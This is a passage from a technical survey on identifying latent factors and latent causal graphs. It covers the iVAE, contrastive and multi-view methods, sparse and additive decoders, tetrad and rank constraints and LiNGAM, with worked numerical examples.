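Suppose two Gaussian factors have a correlation of 0.5 both by day and by night, and their variances are again (1, 1) and (4, 1). The coordinates s₁ − 0.35s₂ and s₂ − 0.18s₁ are uncorrelated in both contexts, up to rounding. A model that assumes independence given the context therefore fits these data perfectly but recovers the wrong factors. For Gaussian data with two contexts, some linear change of coordinates always removes the correlation in both. With a third context, usually no single change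 removes it in all three, so a poor fit may reveal the problem.

#### Tests of the iVAE

In simulations with five factors and 40 segments of 1,000 points, the iVAE reached an MCC above 0.95. An ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE failed to recover the factors. Only the iVAE received the segment labels, so the comparison shows the value of this extra information more than that of the architecture.

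The iVAE did slightly better than time-contrastive learning on the same kind of data, and much better on a second dataset designed to expose a weakness of classifiers. In that dataset, the mean of one observed variable changed so strongly between segments that the classifier learned to identify the segment accurately from this variable alone, without separating the factors. The theory behind time-contrastive learning assumes a perfect classifier, which high accuracy doesn't guarantee. The iVAE avoided this problem because it has to model the whole distribution.

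Khemakhem and colleagues applied the iVAE and time-contrastive learning to brain scans of the hippocampus to infer which regions influence which. Both methods produced some anatomically impossible connections, but only those from the iVAE could be explained as indirect effects through other regions. Anatomy is a partial check, because an anatomically possible connection may still be wrong.

The published paper also claimed identifiability for discrete observations, such as black-and-white pixels. Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim, although their simulations still suggested that recovery was possible. *Toward the Identifiability of Comparative Deep Generative Models* (Lopez, Huetter and colleagues, 2024) then gave counterexamples for binary observations and proved that some models of count data, such as the number of RNA molecules per gene in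 a cell, remain identifiable.

#### When nobody records the segments

Time-contrastive learning and the iVAE both require known segment boundaries, and the iVAE also requires a known noise distribution. Hälvä, Le Corff and colleagues (2021) removed both requirements in *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA*. In one of their models, each factor switches between hidden states that follow a Markov chain, so each state depends only on the previous one. This model covers both changes in variance and dependence over time. The theory also applies to data arranged in space, such as the pixels of an image.

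Dependence over time makes it possible to separate the signal from noise of an unknown distribution. The noise at one moment is independent of the noise at the next, so any dependence between successive observations must come from the factors. The theorem recovers individual factors up to coordinate-wise transformations if every factor, except possibly one, has dependence over time that is not quasi-Gaussian.

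Although the theorem assumes nothing about the noise, it substantially restricts the noise-free data. They must not contain an independent Gaussian part in any direction, and very large values must be rarer than under a Laplace distribution.

### Pairs that share some factors

Instead of a label, we may have pairs of pictures that agree in some respects. Suppose a program draws two squares with the same centre p but chooses the half-width r and the colour c afresh for each. We train an encoder to give both pictures the same output. The output h, as a function of the true factors, then satisfies h(p, r, c) = h(p, r′, c′) for all the values that can occur, so it can depend only on p.

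A constant output would also satisfy this equation, so training has to keep the output informative, for example by pushing apart the outputs for unrelated pictures. If the output distinguishes every value of p, it is an invertible function of p, and we have recovered this single factor without seeing its value.

Which factors we can recover this way depends on which ones the pairs share. If the pairs always share both coordinates of the position, p and q, the encoder may return any invertible combination of them, so we recover position only as a block. Pairs that share p but not q would isolate p. We can also isolate a factor that no pair shares on its own. For example, if some pairs share centre and half-width, and others share half-width and colour, only half-width is shared in both groups. To recover all three factors, we also need pairs that share centre and colour. We must also know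 or infer which pairs belong to which group, because an output that matches within every pair in all three groups would be constant everywhere.

Augmentation produces such pairs artificially, for example by making two versions of one photograph with random crops and colour changes. The factors that the augmentation leaves alone are called content, and those it changes are called style. By the argument above, an encoder that gives both versions the same output, and otherwise keeps as much information as possible, recovers the content as a block, without separating the factors within it. The style may depend on the content, provided it still varies enough for each value of the content.

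The choice of augmentation therefore determines what counts as content. If we change the colours at random, the encoder discards colour, which is harmless for recognising chairs but not for judging whether a tomato is ripe. If the augmentation never changes the lighting, lighting becomes part of the content.

### Several views of the same factors

A video and its soundtrack, or two cameras in one room, record the same factors through different mixing functions. A noiseless second view does not help identify those factors. If x₁ = g₁(s) and x₂ = g₂(s), and an invertible map m entangles the factors without changing their distribution, then the entangled factors m(s) produce exactly the same pairs through the mixing functions g₁∘m⁻¹ and g₂∘m⁻¹.

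A second view can help identify the factors when it records a slightly different version of each one. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) studies a model in which one view mixes the factors and the other mixes a randomly disturbed version of them. If we treat the disturbed factors as the next moment of a time series, this becomes the problem that permutation-contrastive learning solves. The disturbance acts on each factor separately, which distinguishes the factors from mixtures of them, so the method can recover single factors. Unlike successive video frames in the earlier theory, the two views can have different mixing functions. If both views are disturbed, we can recover the factors only up to the disturbance.

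Sometimes one view shows some of the factors directly. In *Discovery of Single Independent Latent Variable*, Shaham, Katz and colleagues (2021) used an existing set of pictures of two rotating figures, a bulldog and a bunny, taken by one camera that captured both and another that captured only the bulldog. They trained an autoencoder to reconstruct the picture of both figures from a code together with the picture of the bulldog. They also trained a second network to predict the bulldog's position from the code, and trained the encoder to make that prediction fail. They wanted the code to contain the bunny's angle and nothing about the bulldog.

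Shaham and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the observed part, the code has the same entropy as the hidden part and, together with the observed part, determines the hidden part. They call this recovery up to an entropy-preserving transformation, but the transformation may depend on the observed part. For example, if the bunny's angle is uniform, the sum of the two angles, modulo 360 degrees, is independent of the bulldog's angle, and subtracting the bulldog's angle from it gives the bunny's. The sum therefore meets both conditions, yet it changes when only the bulldog turns. If the hidden part is a single number on a line and the encoder is smooth, the code must be an increasing or decreasing function of that number. The problem therefore arises only for angles, discrete factors and hidden parts with several dimensions.

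The same problem affects comparisons between two data sets, such as untreated cells and cells with an altered gene. Lopez and colleagues model both kinds of cell with background variables z, which are standard Gaussian. They add salient variables s, which are zero in untreated cells and standard Gaussian in altered cells. Suppose there are two background variables and one salient variable, and we rotate the background variables by an angle s. Untreated cells don't change, because the angle is zero. The distribution of altered cells doesn't change either, because a standard Gaussian has the same distribution after any rotation. But the new background variables depend on the genetic change.

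This rotation is no longer possible if the mixing function is injective and piecewise affine (linear plus a shift within each of many regions, as in networks with ReLU units). Lopez and colleagues prove that the background and salient variables can then be separated as two blocks, in a sense close to the definition that von Kügelgen and colleagues used in 2021 for content and style. The guarantee also requires the model to have the right number of variables in each block. A model with too many can entangle the blocks again, though in their experiments a penalty on dependence between the blocks reduced this problem considerably.

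## Identification from restrictions on how latent variables produce the data

The guarantee for comparing two kinds of cell depended on a piecewise affine mixing function. Restricting the mixing function can also help identify the factors from a single data set with no labels or time index, because it rules out some of the functions that a false set of factors would need to reproduce the data.

### Piecewise affine mixing of clustered factors

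*Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) studies the model x = g(z) + ε, where g is piecewise affine, the noise ε has a known distribution, and z is drawn from a mixture of Gaussians. The identifiable VAE needs a label for each observation, but this approach doesn't require knowing which mixture component an observation came from, or even how many components there are.

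Suppose two models of this kind give the same data. Around a typical observation both mixing functions are affine, so if both are also one-to-one there, the two latent vectors behind each observation differ only by an affine map. This map therefore turns one mixture density into the other on a small patch. The density of a Gaussian mixture is analytic, so its values on any small patch determine it everywhere, and the same affine map must relate the two mixtures everywhere. The rotated-Gaussian map of non-Gaussian factors is no longer a counterexample, because a mixing function that undoes it has to bend smoothly and so can't be affine on small patches.

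Kivva and colleagues require the mixing function g to be one-to-one only over some patch of the data, and they require that almost no observation could have come from infinitely many latent vectors. The distribution of the latent variables is then determined up to an affine map. If g is also continuous and invertible, it too is determined up to an affine map. Without further assumptions this is the best possible result, since an affine map turns one Gaussian mixture into another, and g can be changed to undo the map while remaining piecewise affine. With a single Gaussian, the model is an ordinary VAE with a ReLU decoder, and a rotation of the factors remains undetermined.

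Two further conditions determine the factors up to their order, scale and origin. The factors must be independent within each cloud, and there must be two clouds between which no two factors have the same ratio of variances. With two factors, variances of (1, 1) in one cloud and (4, 1) in the other meet the second condition, because the ratios are 4 and 1. This is the earlier example of the day and night recordings, but without a record of which were made at night.

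If g folds the latent space, the data may not determine the latent variables even up to an affine map. For example, let g(z) = |z|, and take three equally likely clouds with the same variance, centred at −2, −1 and 3. Clouds centred at −2, 1 and 3 give the same data, because |z| has the same distribution for a cloud at −1 as for one at 1. But no affine map turns one set of centres into the other, since the gaps between neighbouring centres are 1 and 4 in the first set and 3 and 2 in the second.

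Many physical laws are also not piecewise affine. In the electrical circuit, voltage is the product of current and resistance, and a product of two variables isn't affine on any region, however small. A ReLU network can approximate the product as closely as we like, and Kivva and colleagues stress that their models can approximate any distribution, but a ReLU network can approximate the entangled alternatives just as well. If the factors are independent and not Gaussian, a decoder with enough pieces can nearly undo the rotated-Gaussian map and so produce almost the same data from the wrong factors. By the theorem, such a decoder never fits perfectly, but Kivva and colleagues leave open how much data we would need to detect the misfit. In 50 small simulated models, where they could calculate the likelihood by numerical integration, the true parameters were always its unique maximum.

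### Factors that affect only some observed variables

Another restriction concerns which observed variables each factor affects. Suppose that one biological process, z₁, drives two genes and another, z₂, drives a third, with these weights:

| | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gene 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Gene 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gene 3 | 0 | 3 |

Three of the six weights are non-zero. We can describe the same data with new factors w₁ and w₂, where z₁ = aw₁ + bw₂ and z₂ = cw₁ + dw₂. The rows of the new table are (2a, 2b), (a, b) and (3c, 3d). Since the change is invertible, a and b can't both be zero, and neither can c and d. If a and b are both non-zero, the first two rows contain four non-zero weights. If c and d are both non-zero, the third row contains two, and the total is at least four. The total stays at three only if one of a and b is zero and one of c and d is zero, in which case the new factors are the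 old ones reordered and rescaled. A rotation by 45 degrees, for example, makes all six weights non-zero. So we can find the true factors by looking for the description with the fewest non-zero weights, even if the factors are Gaussian or correlated.

This works less well when factors share observed variables. Suppose a program picks the left edge and the width of a square, and we observe the left edge, the right edge and the width. The right edge is the sum of the two factors, so the table has four non-zero weights. We would also get four non-zero weights if we took the right edge and the width as the factors, with the left edge as their difference, or if we took the two edges as the factors. We therefore can't use sparsity to choose between these descriptions. Replacing the sum with an invertible curved relation wouldn't help, because we could still calculate any one of the three quantities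 from the other two.

More measurements can give the true description fewer non-zero weights than its alternatives. Moran and Aragam describe a condition from factor analysis in which each factor has at least two anchor features, observed variables that depend on that factor alone. We don't need to know in advance which variables these are. If we measured the left edge and the width twice each, the true description would have six non-zero weights and each of the two alternatives would have seven.

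An older solution in factor analysis requires the first observed variable to depend only on the first factor, the second only on the first two factors, and so on, with positive weights on the diagonal of the weight matrix. Any rotation of the factors would break this pattern, so the solution is unique for a given order of the variables, but it depends on that order. Unless the order reflects something real, the factors are statistically identifiable but not structurally identifiable.

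For a nonlinear mixing function, the slopes in the Jacobian take the place of the weights in the table. Matthes, Han and Shen (2026), in *Mechanistic Independence*, prove that single factors are recoverable up to an invertible change of each if three conditions hold:

- no factor's set of affected variables contains another's;
- the learned decoder has no more non-zero slopes than the true one;
- mixing factors never cancels a slope, so a mixture of two factors affects everything that either of them affects.

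The square's left edge and width meet the first condition but not the third. Matthes and colleagues also show that the third condition is unnecessary for single-variable factors if each factor shares fewer than half of its affected variables with the others, because mixing then adds more non-zero slopes than it can cancel. In the square example, each factor shares exactly half.

Cancellation can even depend on the sign of a single weight. In one of their examples, three factors each affect three of six observed variables, and each pair of factors has one variable in common. Adding the three columns of weights cancels all three shared entries, so a description that mixes all the factors is as sparse as the true one, although mixing only two of them would be detectable. Reversing the sign of one weight leaves the pattern of zeros unchanged, but the three entries can no longer cancel together,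 so the factors become identifiable.

In images, the condition on sets fails whenever one factor affects every pixel, as lighting does, because those pixels include all the ones that any single object affects. The condition also fails for the colour and position of a single square on a black background. A small movement changes only the pixels along the square's edges, while a change of colour alters both those pixels and the interior. This kind of sparsity is therefore better suited to separating objects than to separating the properties of one object.

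### Perpendicular effects

Gresele and colleagues start from a room in which several people talk at once and microphones record the mixture. Each speaker's position determines how strongly each microphone picks up their voice. It would be a coincidence if one speaker's position were finely adjusted to another's, and independent mechanism analysis expresses this idea by requiring perpendicular columns in the Jacobian J of the mixing function:

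|det J| = ‖∂g/∂s₁‖ · ‖∂g/∂s₂‖ · … · ‖∂g/∂sₙ‖.

The left side is the volume of the parallelepiped spanned by the columns, and the right side is the product of their lengths. These are equal only when the columns are orthogonal, so each factor must change the observations in a direction orthogonal to those of the other factors.

The condition excludes the ordinary Darmois construction. With two variables, the first observed variable in this construction depends only on the first rank, so the columns of the Jacobian have the form (a, b) and (0, c). They are perpendicular only if bc = 0. Since c can't be zero in an invertible map, b must be zero, which means the second observed variable doesn't depend on the first rank. That happens only if the observed variables are independent.

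An earlier formalisation of the same idea required the distribution of the factors to be unrelated to the mixing function. Gresele and colleagues prove that this requirement doesn't make the factors identifiable, because it holds automatically for uniform factors, which the Darmois construction always returns.

Perpendicular columns aren't enough on their own to identify the factors either. Matthes and colleagues note that even if the mixing function preserves all small distances, the factors are determined only up to an affine map unless we also assume something about their distribution. The usual assumption is that the factors are independent, but this doesn't rule out a rotation if they are standard Gaussian and the columns are equally long.

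The condition fails when two speakers stand side by side. If two microphones pick up one voice with strengths 0.8 and 0.6 and the other with strengths 0.6 and 0.8, both columns of the mixing matrix have length 1, but its determinant is only 0.28. A method that requires perpendicular columns would have to return a mixture of the two voices.

### Objects that add up to a picture

An additive decoder draws each object separately and adds the results pixel by pixel, x = g₁(s₁) + g₂(s₂) + …, where each sᵢ may hold several latent variables, such as an object's position and colour. The effect of changing one object then can't depend on the state of another, so the cross derivatives ∂²x/∂sᵢ∂sⱼ are zero for i ≠ j.

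To see why this limits mixing, suppose that each of two objects has one latent variable, and try s₁ = aw₁ + bw₂ and s₂ = cw₁ + dw₂. If the new description is also additive, its cross derivative must be zero:

ab · g₁″(s₁) + cd · g₂″(s₂) = 0.

Both g₁″ and g₂″ are vectors with one entry per pixel. If neither is a multiple of the other, ab and cd must both be zero, so the new variables are the old ones reordered and rescaled. If the decoder is linear, both vectors are zero and the equation allows any mixing. The method therefore requires a nonlinear decoder, even though nonlinearity makes most identification problems harder.

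A curved change of variables adds terms that contain first derivatives. Matthes and colleagues therefore require that no combination of an object's second derivatives can be built from first derivatives and the other objects' second derivatives. Their theorem, which extends a 2023 result by Lachapelle and colleagues, then recovers each object's variables as a block, but it doesn't separate position from colour within a block.

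Additivity fails when one object hides part of another. If a square of brightness 0.6 covers part of a square of brightness 0.3, the overlapping pixels have brightness 0.6, but an additive decoder would make them 0.9. Shadows and reflections cause similar errors. An additive decoder can represent semi-transparent objects only if their colours add exactly and nothing refracts the light.

Matthes and colleagues trained an autoencoder with an additive decoder on pictures of two balls that varied in position and colour. It scored 99.6 out of 100 on a measure of how well each block of the code matched one ball. They had removed every picture in which one ball covered another, because such overlap violates the assumption of additivity. The result shows that training can find the right solution when the assumption holds, but the experiment did not test how well the method tolerates violations.

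The two balls differed only in position and colour, so exchanging their latent variables didn't change the picture. If the balls smoothly swap positions and colours, the final picture is therefore identical to the first. The encoder gives identical pictures the same code, so at some point during the swap it must jump from one assignment of balls to blocks to the other. The trained encoder did jump, but the jump wasn't visible in the reconstructed pictures. For this reason, Matthes and colleagues define disentanglement through the decoder, which doesn't have to jump.

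### Defining factors by what they do

Matthes and colleagues define a factor by how it acts on the observations, rather than by statistical independence, and call factors mechanistically independent if they act separately in some specified sense. Such factors can still be correlated. For example, a square and a circle in different parts of a picture can act on separate pixels, however strongly their positions are correlated. But the factors need some freedom to vary separately, in that every combination that occurs must have neighbours in which only one factor has changed.

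There are several ways to act separately, and the table lists four for pictures of several objects.

| Condition | When it can fail |
|---|---|
| No pixel responds to two objects | there are shadows, reflections, transparency or partial occlusion |
| No latent variable of one object affects all the pixels that a variable of another affects | an object is visible only through its reflection |
| Any mixing of the objects' variables increases the number of non-zero slopes | objects with one variable each share at least half of their pixels |
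| The picture is a sum of separate objects | colours don't add where objects overlap |

The first condition implies the other three. Each condition is paired with a requirement that no factor can be divided into parts that act separately in the same sense. If one "object" were really two balls that move independently, a learned code could pair either ball with something else. Together with the technical conditions described above, this requirement makes it possible to recover each object's variables as a block.

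Solutions that satisfy these conditions can be hard to find, because computers can't efficiently minimise the number of non-zero slopes. Matthes and colleagues tested a substitute penalty. For each observed variable, it multiplies the sizes of the variable's responses to each pair of factors and adds up the products. They trained 120 models on synthetic data in which neighbouring factors shared between 0 and 50 per cent of their observed variables. The penalty worked reliably when the overlap was small. As the overlap grew, training settled more often on poor solutions, even though a good one may still have been identifiable in theory.

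### What survives when full recovery fails

Often some latent variables affect exactly the same observed variables, and none of these patterns can separate them. In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) study what a sparse decoder still determines in such cases. For any two groups of observed variables, such as camera readings and microphone readings, some latent variables affect both groups, some only the first and some only the second. Zheng and colleagues state that the learned code keeps these three sets separate and also determines which latent variables affect which observed ones, up to relabelling. Comparing more groups divides the latent variables into smaller sets, like the regions of a Venn diagram. If each latent variable has a region to itself, the code recovers all of them.

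Part of this guarantee seems to need a further assumption. Suppose the microphone records z₂ and the camera records z₁ + z₂³. If we replace z₁ with w = z₁ + z₂, the camera's reading becomes w − z₂ + z₂³ and the microphone's is still z₂. The data and the pattern of dependence are the same, but w, which affects only the camera, contains z₂, which affects both devices. We can't mix z₁ into the shared variable in the same way, because the microphone would then depend on something that affects only the camera. Sparsity therefore keeps variables private to one group out of the shared ones, but the recovered private variables may still contain shared ones. If z₁ and z₂ were independent, w and z₂ would be correlated, so assuming independence would rule out this replacement, but the theorem doesn't assume it.

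Zheng and colleagues emphasise that the true pattern needn't be sparse as long as it is diverse. For example, ten sensors could each respond to nine of ten factors, with each sensor missing a different one, which makes 90 connections out of a possible 100. A decoder that treats each sensor reading as its own factor has only ten connections, so it would incur a smaller penalty on connections than the true decoder. The theorem rules out this decoder by assuming that genuine dependences don't cancel everywhere when we change from the true factors to the learned ones. This condition involves the learned decoder as well as the true one, so it is only partly an assumption about the world.

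They also added a penalty on the decoder's slopes to existing methods and tested them on standard image data sets, with three random seeds each. FactorVAE's DCI disentanglement score rose from 0.48 to 0.58 on Shapes3D and from 0.35 to 0.38 on MPI3D. On Cars3D it rose only from 0.135 to 0.144, well within the variation between seeds. Penalising the code instead, as sparse autoencoders do, slightly lowered all three of FactorVAE's scores. With the decoder penalty, a method based on a diffusion model improved on two data sets and got slightly worse on MPI3D.

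The theorem doesn't readily explain these gains. Under its definition, a pixel depends on a factor if the factor affects that pixel in at least one possible picture. When an object can appear anywhere, its colour, size and position each affect every pixel in some picture, so all three have the same pattern of dependence and the theorem can't be used to separate them. The penalty may still help because within any single picture most pixels depend on only a few factors.

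### Checking the assumptions

Zheng and colleagues object that most of this literature relies on assumptions that can rarely be verified, and that its guarantees usually disappear when an assumption is even mildly wrong. Lopez and colleagues accept that the assumptions of their own theorem may be impossible to verify in practice. Partial guarantees are a good response when a user only needs to know what two groups of measurements have in common. But they replace strong assumptions with weaker ones that are also hard to check, such as the absence of cancellation.

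Some restrictions have testable consequences. Suppose two genes are anchor features of the same process in a linear model with independent noise. Both then covary with every other gene only through that process, so the ratio of their covariances with a third gene is the same whichever third gene we choose. If the ratios differ by more than sampling error, the two genes aren't anchors of the same process.

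We can test additivity if we can move the objects ourselves. We photograph objects A and B in all four combinations of two states each. If the pictures are additive, A₁B₁ + A₂B₂ equals A₁B₂ + A₂B₁ at every pixel. This test can refute additivity but not prove it, and it requires us to know already what the objects are.

Kivva and colleagues assume piecewise affine mixing with clustered factors, an assumption that can't be tested against data. Models that satisfy it can approximate every distribution. This flexibility makes their result attractive, but it also makes the models compatible with any finite data set.

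They can offer evidence about architectures instead. They prove that, under simple conditions on the layers, almost all ReLU networks satisfy their requirement on one-to-one mixing. Several popular autoencoders already use mixtures of Gaussians, and the researchers trained one of these ten times on the MNIST handwritten digits. With ReLU units, the mean correlation coefficient between runs was 0.70, or 0.91 on a weaker version that allows for an affine change. This supports statistical identifiability up to an affine map.

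It is much weaker evidence that the runs found the factors behind the digits. Kivva and colleagues caution that a common architecture describes the estimator and not necessarily the process that produced the data. For example, a ReLU decoder trained on measurements from the circuit is piecewise affine, even though voltage is the product of current and resistance, which is not a piecewise affine function.

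## Latent variables that influence one another

Most of the methods described so far assume that the factors are independent, at least within each context or cluster. But latent variables often influence one another. In the electrical circuit, temperature changes resistance, and resistance changes voltage. In such cases we want to recover both the variables and the latent causal graph, a directed graph without cycles whose arrows show which latent variable influences which.

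### Structural equations and the mixing matrix

A structural equation model computes each variable from its direct causes and a noise term of its own. In the linear version, z = Bz + e. Each entry of the matrix B is the direct effect of one latent variable on another, and the noise terms in e are independent. Solving for z gives z = (I − B)⁻¹e. If the observed variables are x = Az, then

x = A(I − B)⁻¹e.

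This is a linear ICA model with mixing matrix A(I − B)⁻¹. If the noise terms are non-Gaussian, ICA recovers them and the mixing matrix, up to order and scale. But it can't separate A, the effects of the latent variables on the data, from B, their effects on one another.

Suppose z₁ is a temperature and z₂ a resistance, both measured as deviations from their averages, with z₁ = e₁ and z₂ = 0.5z₁ + e₂. Each has its own sensor, so the readings are e₁ and 0.5e₁ + e₂. Two latent variables that don't influence each other, e₁ and e₂, would produce the same readings if the second sensor responded to both. But the two models differ under interventions. If we hold the second latent variable at zero, the second sensor reads zero in the first model and 0.5e₁ in the second.

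The same problem affects every linear latent graph. For any other acyclic matrix of effects B′, the mixing matrix A′ = A(I − B)⁻¹(I − B′) gives the same data. So unless we restrict A, data collected without intervening are compatible with every latent graph. Xu, Hyvärinen and Magliacane (2026), in *Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding*, arrive at a product of the same form as A′ when the observed variables also influence one another.

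### Explaining away

Even if we know the whole model, it can be difficult to infer the latent variables behind a single observation. Suppose an alarm goes off whenever there is a fire, a burglary or both, and that fires and burglaries happen independently, each with probability 0.1. The alarm then goes off with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Given the alarm, the probability of a fire is 0.1/0.19 ≈ 0.53, and so is the probability of a burglary. If we then learn that there was a burglary, the probability of a fire returns to 0.1, because the burglary already explains the alarm.

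This effect, known as explaining away, is an example of the general rule that conditioning on a common effect makes its causes dependent. *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in its account of causal graphs.

The usual encoder of a variational autoencoder can't represent this dependence, because it treats the latent variables as independent given the observation. If it gave fire and burglary their correct probabilities of 0.53 each, it would also give a probability of 0.22 to neither having happened, which is impossible once the alarm has gone off. The training objective penalises this error infinitely. The best independent encoder therefore gives one event a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0.1. The lower bound it gives is still 0.64 nats below the true log probability of the alarm, and the event given a probability of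 1 is absent in 47 per cent of alarms. An encoder would avoid this problem if it first inferred whether there was a fire, then inferred whether there was a burglary from both the alarm and the fire.

### Indicators that depend on one latent variable

The classical way to separate A from B is to restrict A by requiring each latent variable to have several indicators that depend on it alone (the anchor features of the previous section). This rules out the second model in the sensor example, because the only sensor that responds to e₂ also responds to e₁.

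Suppose that three test scores depend on one ability, z, and that all four variables have variance 1. Each score is λᵢz plus independent noise, where the number λᵢ is the score's loading. The correlation between two scores is then the product of their loadings. If the three correlations are λ₁λ₂ = 0.72, λ₁λ₃ = 0.63 and λ₂λ₃ = 0.56, then

λ₁² = (0.72 × 0.63)/0.56 = 0.81.

The loadings are therefore 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, or the same numbers with negative signs if we measure the ability in the opposite direction. Two scores aren't enough to determine the loadings, because a correlation of 0.72 could come from loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 or from loadings of 0.96 and 0.75.

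A variable related to a different ability can replace the third score, provided it is correlated with the first two only through z. If its correlations with them are 0.36 and 0.32, the ratio of their loadings is 9/8. Since the product of their loadings is 0.72, the loadings are again 0.9 and 0.8. Two indicators for each latent variable can therefore be enough when the latent variables are correlated.

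Once we know the loadings, we can calculate the correlations between the latent variables. If one score has a loading of 0.9 on one ability, another score has a loading of 0.8 on a second ability, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.36, then the correlation between the abilities is 0.36/(0.9 × 0.8) = 0.5.

We can use these correlations to learn about the latent graph. Suppose the first and second abilities have a correlation of 0.5, the second and third also 0.5, and the first and third 0.25. Since 0.25 = 0.5 × 0.5, the first and third are uncorrelated once we hold the second fixed, which suggests there is no direct arrow between them. We would miss this if we looked only at the scores. With one score per ability and loadings of 0.8, holding the second score fixed leaves a correlation of about 0.06 between the other two scores, because a noisy score doesn't fully control for the ability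 it measures.

### Tetrads and ranks

We also need to find out which observed variables share a latent cause. Suppose a fourth score depends on the same ability with loading 0.6. Its correlations with the other three are 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42. We can divide the four scores into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the correlations within the pairs gives the same result each time:

ρ₁₂ρ₃₄ = ρ₁₃ρ₂₄ = ρ₁₄ρ₂₃ = λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄ = 0.3024.

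These equations are called tetrad constraints. *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2025) traces the underlying structure to work by Charles Spearman in 1914.

Suppose instead that the first two scores depend on one ability and the last two on another, and that the abilities have a correlation of 0.5. Then ρ₁₂ρ₃₄ is still 0.3024, but the other two products are 0.0756. The pattern of equalities shows how to group the scores. *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* (2025) describes earlier clustering algorithms based on this idea. The algorithms assume a pure measurement model, in which the observed variables fall into separate groups according to their latent causes and no observed variable directly influences another.

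A tetrad constraint also restricts the rank of a matrix, which is the number of its linearly independent columns. The correlations of scores 1 and 2 with scores 3 and 4 form a two-by-two matrix. If ρ₁₃ρ₂₄ = ρ₁₄ρ₂₃, the columns of this matrix are proportional, so its rank is 1. One variable then accounts for all the dependence between the two pairs.

Larger blocks let us count latent variables. If six observed variables depend on two latent variables, the three-by-three block between any three of them and the other three usually has rank 2. We need at least three variables on each side, since a two-by-two block can't have a rank above 2 however many latent variables there are.

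A 2010 theorem by Sullivant and colleagues makes the connection exact for linear models. A trek between two variables is either a directed path from one to the other or a pair of directed paths from a common source. For almost all effect sizes, the rank of the covariance matrix between two groups of variables equals the smallest number of variables needed to block every trek between the groups. A variable counts twice if it has to block treks on both sides of their sources. If no set of observed variables of that size could block the treks, at least one of the blocking variables must be latent.

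*A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* (2023) explains that ranks and conditional independences are equally informative when all the variables are observed, but ranks give more information when some are latent. Zhang and colleagues applied a rank-based method to questionnaires. On one about careers, people who liked the idea of studying animal behaviour also tended to like the idea of doing biological research, and the method attributes such patterns to a latent interest.

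Zhang and colleagues then hid some of the variables' names and used the graph, the remaining names and a language model to infer them. For latent variables, their method was 1.5 times as accurate as the best competing method with 20 per cent of the names hidden, and 1.9 times as accurate with 75 per cent. This is useful evidence about the groups of questions, but weaker evidence about the arrows between latent variables, because we can often guess a good name from the questions alone.

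#### When the rank is misleading

The phrase "almost all effect sizes" excludes exact cancellations. Xu and colleagues give an example with two independent Gaussian latent variables, U₁ and U₂, of equal variance. The sum U₁ + U₂ and the difference U₁ − U₂ have zero covariance, and are even independent, although both depend on U₁ and U₂.

Selection bias can also look like a latent cause. *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* describes an "inverse tetrad", in which four variables are independent in the population, but a case enters the data set only if a weighted sum of the variables falls in a certain range. If the variables are Gaussian, selection changes each pair's covariance by an amount proportional to the product of the two variables' weights, so the tetrad constraints hold without any latent cause.

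We can sometimes detect the selection from the signs of the correlations. If all the weights are positive and we keep only cases with a high sum, all the correlations are negative. A single latent cause can't produce this pattern among three or more variables. But if a study recruits only people with very high or very low total scores, the correlations can all be positive, and we can't tell from them that there is no common cause.

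### The direction of an arrow

Correlations can show that two latent variables are related, but often not which one influences the other. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) uses the chain X → Y → W as an example. If all the noise is Gaussian, the same data could come from X ← Y → W or from X ← Y ← W. In all three graphs, X and W are independent given Y, but changing X changes W only in X → Y → W.

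Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are called Markov equivalent. They connect the same pairs of variables and have the same unshielded colliders, which are variables with two direct causes that aren't directly connected to each other. We can therefore recognise X → Y ← W from correlations alone. X and W are independent but become dependent when we condition on Y, as with the fire and the burglary.

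We can use non-Gaussian noise to determine the remaining directions. Suppose X causes Y through Y = X + e, where X and the noise term e are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Only the regression in the causal direction leaves a residual that is independent of the regressor. If we regress Y on X, the residual is e, which is independent of X. If we regress X on Y, the best slope is ½ and the residual is (X − e)/2, which is uncorrelated with Y but not independent of it. The residual must be 0 when Y is 2, because X and e are then both 1, but it can be anything between −1 and 1 when Y is 0.

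Both Y and the reverse residual contain X and e. Two such sums can be independent only if X and e are both Gaussian, by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. So one non-Gaussian noise term is enough to find the direction between two variables. *Causal discovery of linear acyclic models with arbitrary distributions* (2012) extends this to larger graphs in which some noise terms are Gaussian and others are not, and describes exactly which graphs remain indistinguishable. It assumes that all variables in the graph are observed.

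When every variable is observed, A is the identity matrix, so ICA recovers (I − B)⁻¹ up to order and scale. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that both can be determined if the model is acyclic, because I − B then has ones on its diagonal, and putting its rows in the wrong order would put a zero there. Estimating B this way is called LiNGAM, for linear non-Gaussian acyclic model.

Comparing residuals is harder with latent variables, because we see them only through noisy indicators. A second indicator of each variable can solve this problem. Suppose L₂ = bL₁ + u, where L₁ has indicators x₁ = L₁ + ε₁ and x₂ = L₁ + ε₂, and L₂ has indicators y₁ = L₂ + δ₁ and y₂ = L₂ + δ₂. We can estimate b by dividing the covariance of y₁ and x₂ by that of x₁ and x₂. The residual y₁ − bx₁ equals u + δ₁ − bε₁, which is independent of x₂. If we exchange the roles of x and y, the residual and y₂ both contain L₁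 and u, so they are dependent unless L₁ and u are both Gaussian. The triad constraint and the generalized independent noise condition develop this idea. *A generalized tetrad constraint* mentions both as criteria for latent graphs.

As Ni explains, a linear graph with Gaussian noise is also identifiable if all the noise terms have equal variance. A variable without causes then has a smaller variance than any variable with causes, so we can find it first, remove its contribution to the others and repeat. But changing a variable's units can break the assumption of equal variances, which is particularly hard to justify for latent variables because the data don't determine their scale. Non-Gaussianity doesn't depend on units, although noise that is close to Gaussian gives little information about causal direction in a finite sample.

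### Hierarchies of latent variables

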